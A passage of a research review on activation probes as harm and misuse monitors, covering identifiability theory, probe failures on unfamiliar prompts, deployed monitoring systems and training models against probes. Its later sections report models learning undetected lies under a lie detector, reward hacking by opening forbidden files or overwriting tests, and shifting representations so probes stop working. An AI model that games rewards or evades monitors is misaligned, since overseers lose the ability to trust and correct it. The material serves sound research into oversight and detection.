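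To estimate how many such directions there are, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how activations varied across 200 prompts, and found appreciable variation in at most 139 directions. However, activations from 200 prompts can't vary in more than 199 directions, so most of a space with thousands of dimensions would look unused whatever the model did. The model might also still respond if someone pushed its activations in a direction in which they rarely vary.

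They also steered Llama-3.1-8B and a smaller Qwen model towards five traits, including formality and truthfulness, then added random vectors at right angles to the steering vector. Automatic classifiers scored the resulting text for each trait. The scores changed by only about 0.12 standard deviations on average. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference abstract of the same work, reports that 95–100% of the steering effect remained.

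Adding these vectors hardly moved the trait scores but did change the model's output. When the added vector was as long as the steering vector, it shifted the next-token scores by between 54% and 105% as much as steering had. The vectors in the proof leave every output unchanged, so these were not the same kind. The experiment shows only that a classifier for one trait can miss large changes in what the model predicts.

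In another test, two methods of finding a sentiment vector for Llama gave vectors that pointed partly in opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54), but the sentiment scores were similar. This could mean both vectors worked or neither had much effect.

The abstract lists four kinds of extra structure that can restore identifiability: statistical independence, sparsity, checks across several environments and consistency across layers. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge in the full paper that they didn't test whether constraints such as independence or sparsity restore it. They did compare vectors across new topics and genres, and the ambiguity mostly remained.

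A probe reads activations without changing them, so this result doesn't apply to it directly. But probe weights have a similar ambiguity, which can be proved exactly. Suppose a developer trains a linear probe on 200 prompts with 4,096-entry activations. At least 3,896 independent directions are perpendicular to all 200 activations, and adding any of them to the weights leaves every training score unchanged. The training data therefore can't determine those parts of the weights, yet they affect the score of any new prompt whose activation has a component in those directions. Penalising large weights makes the solution unique by setting those parts to zero, but the zeros come from the penalty, not from evidence about harm.

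### What the theorems would allow a developer to conclude

Roeder and colleagues' theorem has a practical use if its assumptions hold. A developer with a probe for one model could run a second, equivalent model on the same unlabelled prompts, estimate the matrix $M$ that relates their activations, and convert the weights from $w$ to $M^{-\top}w$. The second model would then have a probe with identical scores, without any new labels. The other results would support different conclusions:

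| Result | Conclusion for a harm probe, if the assumptions hold | What the developer would still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Roeder and colleagues | A linear probe on the last layer has an exact counterpart in any equivalent model | The original probe detects harm |
| Marconato and colleagues | If a linear probe predicts one model's answer to "Is this harmful?", equivalent models have such a probe too | The model's answers are right |
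| Nielsen and colleagues | Models with close enough log-probabilities have similar last layers | The models are close enough for the bound to be informative |
| Rajendran and colleagues | The recovered value is harmfulness, up to scale and shift | The filters depended on harmfulness alone |
| Liu and colleagues, repaired | The last activation determines the probability of a harmful goal given the text | The probe can read it, and it suits the people who use the product |
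| Venkatesh and Kurapath | Successful steering doesn't make a harm direction unique | Which direction the model uses |

Only Rajendran and colleagues' theorem would show that a score depends on harmfulness and not on framing. It requires selecting prompts by harmfulness alone instead of writing pairs that share exactly the same goal, and this may be no easier. The last-layer theorems avoid both problems because they don't cover what a probe detects.

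## How probes perform on data they were not trained on

None of the theorems so far shows what a probe detects in real prompts, so developers have to rely on tests. The informative tests use prompts from sources that were not in the probe's training data, because a shortcut that works on the training prompts usually also works on other prompts from the same source.

### Tests on unfamiliar prompts

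Wang and colleagues ran such a test on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained the probes on harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful prompts from one of two public collections, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They then tested the probes on harmful prompts from two other collections, HarmBench and AdvBench, and on harmless instructions from Dolly. The table gives the range of accuracy across the seven models.

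| Harmful training prompts | New prompts from the training sources | HarmBench | AdvBench | Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% | 79.2–87.6% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% | 89.0–95.2% |

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is the share that the probe flags at a fixed threshold. A misplaced threshold can lower accuracy even when the probe ranks prompts well, but it can't fully explain the low figures. For six of the seven models, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. For Gemma-3-27B, it flagged about 10% of Dolly and none of HarmBench.

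A likely reason is that ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of instructions. A probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would separate the training sources almost perfectly. It would then classify nearly everything in HarmBench and AdvBench as harmless, because they consist mostly of instructions.

Wang and colleagues ran three further experiments to find out what their probes relied on. First, they trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only counts of words and short phrases. On familiar data these reached 84–100% accuracy, mostly above 95%, so vocabulary alone is enough to do well on these benchmarks. The probes may still rely on something else, and Wang and colleagues did not test the word-count classifiers on the unfamiliar collections.

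In the second experiment, GPT-4o replaced the dangerous words in harmful prompts with innocent ones and kept the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe for harmfulness should classify these rewrites as harmless, but the probes did so for only 8–37% of them.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o paraphrase some of the harmless rewrites. On AdvBench and HarmBench, the share that the probes correctly classified as harmless rose from 21–37% to 83–100%. The researchers conclude that the probes respond to how harmful prompts are phrased. But they don't report how the probes classify paraphrases of the original harmful prompts. If those are also classified as harmless, the rise shows only that the probes treat unfamiliar phrasing as harmless, which would also be a failure to detect harm.

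In the third experiment, the probes flagged 40–80% of XSTest's safe but alarming-sounding prompts. So vocabulary matters as well as phrasing.

### The probe or its training data

One objection to these results is that the probes' training labels recorded only the source dataset, so an example was labelled "harmful" exactly when it came from ForbiddenQuestions. The results may therefore reflect the training data more than what activations contain.

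Wang and colleagues' own results support this objection. When they asked three of the models whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly. The models can evidently distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the probes failed to use whatever information makes that possible.

Wang and colleagues accept that the models understand harm but think that the weakness is inherent in probing, because the same pattern appeared at the first, middle and last layers and a small neural network did hardly better than the linear probe. However, all of these probes were trained on data in which the harmful and harmless prompts came from different sources, so the comparison can't show whether the weakness comes from probing or from the training data. They also plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest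 variation and found harmful prompts close to their harmless rewrites. This shows that phrasing accounts for much of the variation, but a harm direction could still exist among the thousands that the plot leaves out.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, avoided misleading labels by using none. They picked out individual neurons, the model's basic computing units, by looking at which texts activate them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which can learn shortcuts from the labels.

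### Why a probe uses the shortcut

Even if activations encode harmfulness perfectly along one direction, a probe trained on them may learn a different direction. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves a result of this kind for classifiers that maximise the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. The support vector machines that Wang and colleagues used are of this type.

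Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for a harmful goal and −1 for a harmless one. The second is 2 for theatrical framing and −2 for plain framing. In the training data, every harmful prompt has the activation $(1,2)$ and every harmless prompt has $(-1,-2)$.

A probe with weights $(1,0)$ reads the goal alone and makes no mistakes. Its boundary is a distance of 1 from the nearest examples. The maximum-margin probe does better on that measure by using both entries:

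$$s(x)=0.2\,x_1+0.4\,x_2.$$

The probe's boundary is $\sqrt5\approx 2.2$ from the nearest training examples. But a harmful prompt in a plain framing, at $(1,-2)$, scores $0.2-0.8=-0.6$, so the probe classifies it as harmless. The probe gave the framing twice as much weight as the goal, even though the goal was encoded linearly and without noise.

In Kumar, Tan and Sharma's theorem, a probe gives an irrelevant feature some weight if that feature separates the examples closest to the ideal probe's boundary, even if it doesn't separate the rest of the dataset. The amount of weight depends on the scale of the features. Logistic regression has a similar tendency because, on separable data, gradient descent without a penalty moves towards the maximum-margin boundary.

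In this example, adding a single harmful training prompt with the missing combination, at $(1,-2)$, fixes the problem by changing the maximum-margin probe to $(1,0)$. Real probes have to tolerate some training errors, so they would need more than one such prompt. The example suggests that varied training data should help a good deal, and the next measurements support this.

### Holding out each dataset in turn

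David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested linear probes on 13 public collections of prompts. Four contain only harmless prompts, and the other nine include jailbreaks, harmful instructions or prompt injections (text meant to hijack a model by slipping in new instructions). For each of three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, they trained a probe on all but one of the collections, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each collection.

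With this variety in training, probes do much better than in Wang and colleagues' tests. On Llama, AUROC averaged 0.90 over the nine collections that contain malicious prompts, with 0.98 on AdvBench and 0.81 on HarmBench. These figures may slightly overstate how well the probe does on new data, because when AdvBench is the test set, HarmBench remains in the training data and contains similar requests.

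David and Fomin mainly asked whether adding an instruction after the user's message improves the probe. In one version, the instruction tells the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activation at the end of this instruction, and the system then discards the instruction so that it doesn't affect the user's answer. In another version, the classes are called A and B, and the model gets no hint of what they mean. The probe is always trained on the real labels.

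| Language model | AUROC: no instruction | A/B | Malicious/benign | Recall at 1% false positives: no instruction | A/B | Malicious/benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.898 | 0.934 | 0.936 | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.942 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 30% | 34% | 35% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.917 | 0.944 | 0.949 | 18% | 35% | 42% |

The instruction raised AUROC by up to about four percentage points, and the meaningless labels worked about as well as the meaningful ones. So the improvement in ranking doesn't come from telling the model to look for malice. David and Fomin think asking the model to classify anything makes its activations easier to separate. They say explicitly that they aren't claiming their probe reads harmfulness.

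On Llama, however, the meaningless labels lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate, while the meaningful ones raised it by about 20 percentage points. A developer who looked only at AUROC would think the two instructions were interchangeable. The most extreme mismatch between AUROC and recall was on mosscap, a collection of prompt injections, where the probe on Qwen with the malicious/benign instruction had an AUROC of 0.90 but caught only 0.5% of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate.

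David and Fomin also compared the direction of harm across sources. On Gemma, they subtracted the average harmless activation from the average malicious one for each source separately. Without an added instruction, these directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18. A classification instruction raised this to 0.90. On Llama and Qwen, a direction computed from the other sources already worked well on a new one, with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.96. Whether there is a single "harm direction" seems to depend on the model and on where in the text one reads it.

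Better training data doesn't fully close the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar prompts. David and Fomin cite Fomin's earlier *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which found that AUROC was 8 to 16 points lower on held-out collections than in ordinary cross-validation. Fomin found that features identifying particular datasets did not causally explain the gap, so shortcuts of that kind may be only part of the problem.

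### Reading harmfulness or reading refusal

A probe can also be accurate because it predicts whether the language model will refuse. Models refuse many harmful requests, so such a probe will appear to detect harm. It will fail when a jailbreak gets the model to comply, which is when a developer most needs it.

Zhao and colleagues (2025) argued in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that one can avoid this by choosing the right token. They found harmfulness mainly at the last token of the user's instruction, and refusal at the last of the formatting tokens that come between the instruction and the reply. They also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal without changing the model's judgement that the request is harmful. This led them to build a detector called Latent Guard, which reads the instruction token. Let $x_\ell$ be the activation there in layer $\ell$, and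 let $\mu_\ell^+$ and $\mu_\ell^-$ be the average activations for harmful and harmless training prompts. Latent Guard's score is

$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\big[\cos(x_\ell,\mu_\ell^+)-\cos(x_\ell,\mu_\ell^-)\big],$$

the average difference in cosine similarity, and a prompt with a score of at least zero counts as harmful.

In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested this idea on 15 models. They compared 38 activation readers, each combining a type of probe, a training set and one of the two positions.

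Their test for whether a reader follows the model's decision uses disagreements between models. Take all the prompts that model A refuses and model B answers, or the other way round. Let $\pi_A$ be the AUROC with which A's reader predicts A's refusals on these prompts, and $\pi_B$ the same for B. If both readers measured only the harmfulness of the prompt, they would rank the prompts in the same order. But every prompt that A refuses is one that B answers, so if $\pi_A$ were 0.6, $\pi_B$ would have to be 0.4. The statistic

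$$\Pi=\pi_A+\pi_B-1$$

would then be zero. It is positive when each reader follows its own model.

For Latent Guard, the median $\Pi$ was 0.04 at the instruction token and 0.23 just before the reply. The model's probability of starting with a refusal gave 0.45. The difference between the two positions supports Zhao and colleagues' claim that they carry different signals. However, a low $\Pi$ doesn't prove that a reader measures harm, since a word-count classifier takes no input from the model and has a $\Pi$ of zero.

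Mishra and colleagues then measured detection on 2,248 reworded prompts. The harmful ones included prompts with misspellings, slang, persuasive arguments and jailbreaks. The harmless ones included ordinary requests in jailbreak wrappers and everyday instructions with a violent word or two added. Every activation reader they tested had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on familiar data, but the readers' scores differed widely on the reworded prompts.

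| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, instruction token | 0.62 | 23% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 0.78 | 43.9% |
| Linear probe, instruction token | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Word-count classifier | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 0.81 | 39.5% |
| The model's own refusals | – | 32.1% |

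These numbers are medians across the models. Each detector's threshold is set so that it flags as many harmless prompts as the model refused, typically about 4.5%. The linear probe and the word-count and sentence-embedding classifiers were trained on the same 2,000 examples per class, and Latent Guard on 100. Giving Latent Guard 2,000 examples hardly helped it.

At the instruction token, Latent Guard ranks prompts less well than a classifier that only counts words. The linear probe does better, but no better than a classifier on sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a small general-purpose text model. The probe also catches no more than the language model already refuses.

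Latent Guard catches more just before the reply, with a median gain of 7.4 percentage points over the same model's refusals. (The gap between the medians in the table is larger because they can come from different models.) But this is the position where the score follows the model's decision. Of the 38 readers, only those with $\Pi$ of at least 0.25 on the reworded prompts consistently beat the refusals. Training on more harm labels made the fitted probes at this position worse. The linear probe went from a gain of 8.2 points with 100 examples per class to a loss of 2.5 points with 2,000, and its $\Pi$ fell.

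Part of the gain may be an artifact of how Mishra and colleagues identified refusals. They searched for stock phrases, which misses refusals worded differently. An audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method counted as answers found that only 13 gave harmful help. When a probe flags one of the other prompts, it is often detecting a refusal that the search missed.

One harmless prompt was a request for synonyms of "happy" that the writer can "murder" in an essay's opening paragraph. Llama-3-8B answered it, but Latent Guard flagged it as harmful at the instruction token, apparently because of the word "murder". Gemma-3-12B wrongly refused it, and Latent Guard flagged it only at the position just before the reply, where it reproduced the model's mistake.

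The instruction token does have some advantages. With 2,000 examples per class, the linear probe was better than the sentence-embedding classifier at ranking harmful requests in persuasive framings, by 0.11 AUROC, and this held for all 15 models. It was also much better at not flagging innocent prompts that contain violent words. However, when Mishra and colleagues set its threshold using those innocent prompts alone, it flagged 59% of harmless prompts in jailbreak wrappers, so it may have replaced one shortcut with another.

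These results don't cover every kind of probe. Mishra and colleagues tested fairly simple probes that read single positions, on open models with up to 32 billion parameters, whereas deployed probes often combine many positions. But any developer could copy their comparison of a probe with the model's own refusals at the same false-alarm rate. A probe that doesn't beat the refusals adds little protection, whatever its AUROC.

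### One kind of harm or many

A probe's ability to detect harms it was not trained on depends partly on how models represent harm in general. If malware and hate speech share an internal feature, a probe trained on one may detect the other.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found evidence that different kinds of harmful answers depend on some of the same weights. They looked for weights that help a model write harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. Removing only about 0.0005–0.001% of the weights greatly reduced harmful answers, even under jailbreaks. Removing weights they had found using malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

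The shared weights are for producing harmful text. After Orgad and colleagues removed them, the models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger. The sets of weights that mattered for generating, refusing, explaining and detecting harm barely overlapped. The result is therefore little evidence that models detect all harms in the same way, or that a general harm probe would work.

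*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) describes a separate linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons. The probes gave 55 different directions that lay close to a space with far fewer dimensions, so the harms had much in common without being identical.

The two findings are compatible, and neither guarantees that a probe will transfer. Suppose malware requests move the activations along $(1,0)$, fraud requests along $(0.6,0.8)$ and weapons requests along $(0,1)$. All three directions lie in a plane, but a probe trained only on malware, with weights $(1,0)$, responds to fraud 60% as strongly as to malware and doesn't respond to weapons requests at all. A developer who wants to cover all three kinds of harm needs to train on more than one, and to test on kinds left out of the training data.

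### What developers rely on when they use probes

Companies that build probes for real products justify them with tests on new data, strict thresholds and additional checks. None of the work described here uses an identifiability theorem to justify a probe.

Kramár and colleagues, whose work informed Google's probes for Gemini, found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. This can happen when a probe averages over tokens, because a harmful passage of 100 tokens makes up half of a 200-token prompt but only 0.1% of a 100,000-token one. To fix this, they designed probes that respond to the highest-scoring part of the text. One version computes a weighted average within each of many overlapping windows and takes the largest.

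They then tested the probes on conversations with several turns, on known jailbreaks and against attackers who adapt to the probe. Changing the probes' design solved the length problem, but good results across all these conditions also required varied training data. They got the best accuracy with little compute by combining a probe with a second language model that checks uncertain cases.

Such a combination is called a cascade. If the probe sends 5% of traffic to the second model, the second model uses about a twentieth of the compute it would need to check everything. If it then clears 95% of the innocent conversations it receives, the final false-alarm rate is only about 0.25%. The drawback is that attacks the probe misses never reach the second model. If each stage catches 90% of the attacks that reach it, the cascade catches 81%.

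*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie et al., 2025) also recommends using a probe as a first filter. Its probes, trained on artificial conversations and tested on real ones, did about as well as medium-sized language models with roughly a millionth of the compute. David and Fomin report that probe recall at a 1% false positive rate was 43%, against about 55% for the best language-model monitor. McKenzie and colleagues labeled conversations by whether they might lead to significant harm. This includes people asking for help in a medical emergency, so a high score doesn't imply malicious intent.

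Anthropic's evaluation in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) relies more heavily on attacks by people. The system combines probes with other classifiers and uses about an eighth of the computation of a similar cascade without probes. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break it. None found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that reliably extracts detailed answers to a whole set of questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This result is evidence about the whole system, in which another classifier may compensate for a probe that relies on shortcuts.

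The most detailed recent measurements come from Reflection AI's *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026). The team built a probe with about 350,000 weights for the company's Beam model. The probe reads the activations at every token and carries a running summary forward, so its score can rise when a conversation turns harmful and fall again if the model refuses. They trained it on about a million labelled pieces of conversation between users and AI agents, some real and others from an automated attacker.

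They set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. On test conversations, it caught 93.1% of the harmful pieces, compared with 72.7% for the language model Kimi K3. A language model produced the labels through a slow procedure with many questions about each piece, so the 93.1% measures agreement with that procedure. The test conversations came from the same mix of sources as the training data, as they did in the tests where Wang and colleagues' probes reached 98%.

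Fortunately, Alfano and colleagues also tested the probe elsewhere without moving the threshold:

- On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, it flagged 0.56%, far below the 5% target. The three language models in the comparison flagged at most 0.09%, although they judged whole sessions and the probe judged every token.
- On 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless single requests about cybersecurity, it caught 78.7% and wrongly flagged 5.7%. The language models caught slightly fewer, 75–77%, and wrongly flagged only 2–3%.
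- On recorded attacks by an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, it cut the share of attempts that both succeeded and went unflagged from 8.27% to 0.56%.

The probe loses much less performance on new data than Wang and colleagues' probes did, but it no longer outperforms the language models on single requests at low false-alarm rates. Its threshold is less stable than its ranking. A threshold set to flag 1% of harmless conversations flagged 2% of harmless single requests.

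The attack result calls for some caution because, for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks given to Gray Swan's attacker, at least one successful attack got past the probe. The attacker also got no feedback from the probe, so it could not search for wordings the probe would miss.

### Asking the model instead

The models that Wang and colleagues tested recognised harmful prompts when asked, even though the probes on their activations did not detect them. Anthropic now uses this ability to detect misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking it to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence reason for the assessment.

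This takes little extra computation, for much the same reason as a probe. The model has already processed the conversation and only has to write a few more tokens. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 puts the added computation at less than 2% in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026).

At a 1% false positive rate on Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement between two AI systems, so they don't account for misuse that both miss. But Zhang and colleagues also report that, since June 2026, self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

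Self-assessment also seems to transfer well to new kinds of harm. According to 凤凰网, when Anthropic removed all fraud examples from the training data, the model still caught more than 80% of fraud cases. This would make sense if the training mostly teaches the model to report a judgement it can already make. A probe, by contrast, has to learn what harm is from its labelled examples.

But self-assessment isn't independent of the model it monitors, a weakness that Mishra and colleagues identified in probes. A cover story that gets Claude to help may also lead it to judge the conversation harmless. The assessment does come after the response, so it can take into account what Claude wrote.

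Self-assessment is also much less useful for blocking attacks as they happen. 凤凰网 reports that when Anthropic tested it for this purpose, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. Attackers who are blocked learn that their wording failed and can try another. Anthropic therefore runs the assessments where users can't see them and groups the results by organisation every night, so staff can investigate accounts with several serious flags.

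Grouping flags by account makes an imperfect detector much more useful. Suppose reviewers look at accounts with at least five flags, and the detector's errors are independent. With a 1% false-positive rate, an account with 100 harmless conversations has about a 0.3% chance of reaching five flags. With 78% recall, an account with ten harmful conversations has about a 99% chance. In practice, errors will cluster, because a security researcher may ask the same kind of alarming but legitimate question every day. Reviewers also see an account only after its owner has received the answers.

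## Using a probe to train the model

A detector leaves the model as it is. A developer with a good probe may also want to use it to produce a better model, and there are three common ways to do so:

- Filter the training data by dropping examples that the probe flags.
- Subtract the probe's score from the reward, so that training favours answers with low scores.
- Train the model by other means and keep the probe back as a check on the result.

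Most probes in this section score what the model writes or does, such as giving a harmful answer or lying, rather than the user's request.

### Two ways for a penalty to fall

Training changes the function from text to activations, so the content-style theorem's guarantee for the old activations doesn't cover the new ones.

Let $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ be the distributions of texts that the model writes before and after training, and let $\varphi_0(t)$ and $\varphi_1(t)$ be its activations for a text $t$. A linear probe with weights $w$ gives the text a score of $w\cdot\varphi(t)$. The average score changes by

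$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}[w\cdot\varphi_0]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w\cdot\varphi_0]\Big)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}\big[w\cdot(\varphi_1-\varphi_0)\big].$$

The part in large brackets is the change in behaviour, where the model writes different texts and the probe scores them using the old activations. The last term is the change in representation, where the same texts get different activations.

Suppose harmful answers score 2 on the probe, harmless ones score 0, and half the answers are harmful, so the average is 1. If training cuts the harmful share to 10%, the average falls to 0.2. It also falls to 0.2 if half the answers are still harmful but training has shifted their activations so that each one scores 0.4. The penalty is the same in both cases, and no identifiability theorem lets us determine which one occurred.

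Applying the theorem again to the trained model doesn't show that the old probe still works. Suppose harmful answers have the activation $(2,0)$, harmless ones have $(0,0)$, and the probe's weights are $(1,0)$. If training rotates every activation by 90 degrees, harmful answers move to $(0,2)$ and the old probe scores every answer 0. The content is still as recoverable as before, because a new probe with weights $(0,1)$ would separate the two kinds of answer perfectly.

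Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for the gradient of a probe penalty in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. If the probe's score enters training only as a number in the reward, the gradient directly changes only which texts the model writes. If the gradient also passes through the activations, it directly changes the score a given text receives as well. Even in the first case, the activations can change, because the same weights produce both them and the text.

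A developer can remove the representation term completely by running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model, so that the score is again a fixed function of the text. But training still changes which texts the probe scores, and it favours any text that the probe wrongly scores as harmless.

### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied what happens when a probe influences the training labels. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened.

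They trained a linear lie detector on 5% of the examples and used it to help simulated labellers choose between answers in the rest. A lie that the detector missed was worth 2 points to these labellers, a truthful answer 1, and a lie that it caught −1. Under the paper's formula, the labellers prefer a missed lie to the truth 73% of the time, and a caught lie about 12% of the time. (The paper gives the second figure as 5%.)

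Cundy and Gleave then trained Llama-3.1-8B on these preferences using either DPO or GRPO. DPO learns from the existing pairs of answers. GRPO has the model write several new answers to each question and reinforces those with above-average reward, so the model can find new ways to score well.

With GRPO, how often the trained model lied depended sharply on the detector's recall. A detector that caught 95% of lies produced a model that lied 8% of the time, while one that caught 57% produced a model that lied 93% of the time. Models trained with DPO lied less than 25% of the time at realistic levels of recall.

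The 93% is striking because, with 57% recall, an average lie earns only $2\times0.43-0.57=0.29$ points, compared with 1 for the truth. The model must have found the kinds of lies that the detector tends to miss. The detector always read the original model's activations, so its score was a fixed function of the text. The model still evaded it by changing what it wrote.

The strength of the KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to its starting point, also mattered. At about 70% recall, lying fell towards zero under a strong penalty, but under a weak one about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At about 90% recall, the penalty made much less difference. Cundy and Gleave recommend recall above 90%, a strong KL penalty, methods that explore less, and a separate monitor that isn't used for labelling. Their starting model had already been trained for honesty, which probably helps explain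 why staying close to it worked.

### Harm probes as the training signal

Cundy and Gleave's detector influenced training only through the labels. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) let the gradient pass through the activations and used probes as the only signal for making a model safer. They started with two models that readily comply with harmful requests, and compared fixed-weight probes to probes they updated after every training step.

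Training against fixed probes moved the activations across the probe's boundary and reduced the penalty to zero, but the answers' harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training against updated probes did reduce harmfulness, and a new linear probe could still detect harmfulness afterwards with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, about the same as before training. In a similar experiment on honesty, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

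However, a probe penalty doesn't specify what a good answer looks like. The safer models almost never refused outright. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, one explained how to make a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Many other answers were garbled, especially those from the Mistral model.

Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiment with probe scores as rewards. They used the difference between the average harmful and average harmless activations as the probe's direction. The table gives their results for Mistral-7B.

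| Training | Harmfulness | Safe prompts answered | AUROC of the original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| DPO with a separate judge | 0.25 | 92% | 0.86 |
| Updated probe, gradient through activations | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Reward from the current model's activations | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Reward from a frozen copy's activations | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |

The original probe worked almost as well after training that used the score only as a reward, whether or not the score came from a frozen copy. The comparison changes the probe as well as the gradient, so Fel and colleagues also kept the set-up the same and added only a probe loss with a gradient through the activations. The original probe's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.67. These are single runs, and the model became less harmful but also refused many more safe prompts. With longer training on the frozen copy's scores,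 the answers turned into moralising or repeated refusals, which the probe scored as harmless.

### Goodfire's rewards and reward-hacking monitors

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) reports that Goodfire's method reduced hallucinations by 58%. One set of probes flags doubtful claims in long answers by Gemma-3-12B, the model retracts or corrects them, and other probes reward good corrections. Goodfire has a commercial interest in showing that probes make good rewards.

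Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. An untrained model with the same monitoring and inserted corrections achieved a reduction of about 31%. Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the probes' training data and graded the results.

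The savings are large if the method works. Prasad and colleagues estimate that the probe rewards cost about $3,800 over 300 training steps, compared with $344,000 for Gemini with web search. They ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the model, and Goodfire says on its website that this allows more training "without the student learning to evade our monitors". In the paper, however, Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that this might change with more training.

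In September 2026 Goodfire announced probes for reward hacking, which means getting a high reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that three open models reward hacked in 50–96% of attempts on three benchmarks. The announcement presents the probes as monitors that could pause a run or help find broken tasks, and says that using them to prevent models from learning to hack is still being researched.

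Fel and colleagues reported training results two months later and used synthetic examples from that work to build one of their penalties. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on arithmetic puzzles where it could cheat by opening a forbidden file. Ordinary training raised the cheating rate from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. With a probe penalty, cheating nearly disappeared and the model solved 96–98% of the puzzles honestly. The penalised models also rarely cheated on chess puzzles, which were not part of their training.

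The researchers tested the original probe by running old transcripts through the trained models. The texts were unchanged, so any drop in accuracy came from changes in the models' representations. Accuracy fell from 98% to 57% when the gradient had passed through the probe's score, and to 87–90% when it had not. A newly trained linear probe reached 97–98% in every case.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found a clearer change in representation, even without a gradient through the score. They trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems where it could cheat by overwriting the tests. They then applied the probe to both models on the same text and subtracted the original model's score from the trained model's, which gives the last term in the formula above. The difference averaged −0.24, with scores ranging from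 0 to 1.

Behaviour and representation can also change together. A probe trained on cheating from the same coding problems suppressed cheating in new runs, but its scores for the same texts fell by 0.32. So a developer who sees cheating disappear can't conclude that the probe still works.

### Filtering instead of penalising

A filter doesn't directly reward a low probe score. Wong and colleagues found no change in representation when they dropped flagged answers instead of penalising them, but the model still learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start. A filter with 90% recall leaves 10% of the bad examples in the data, and these are likely to share whatever the probe misses.

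In a second task, a model earned some reward for agreeing with patients' mistaken diagnoses. A simple probe penalty had no effect on this behaviour. Filtering, together with a lower threshold and easier questions, reduced it by 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a task where the model invented biographical facts, the same approach reduced the inventions by only 9 points, because the probe caught only about 30% of those that appeared during training.

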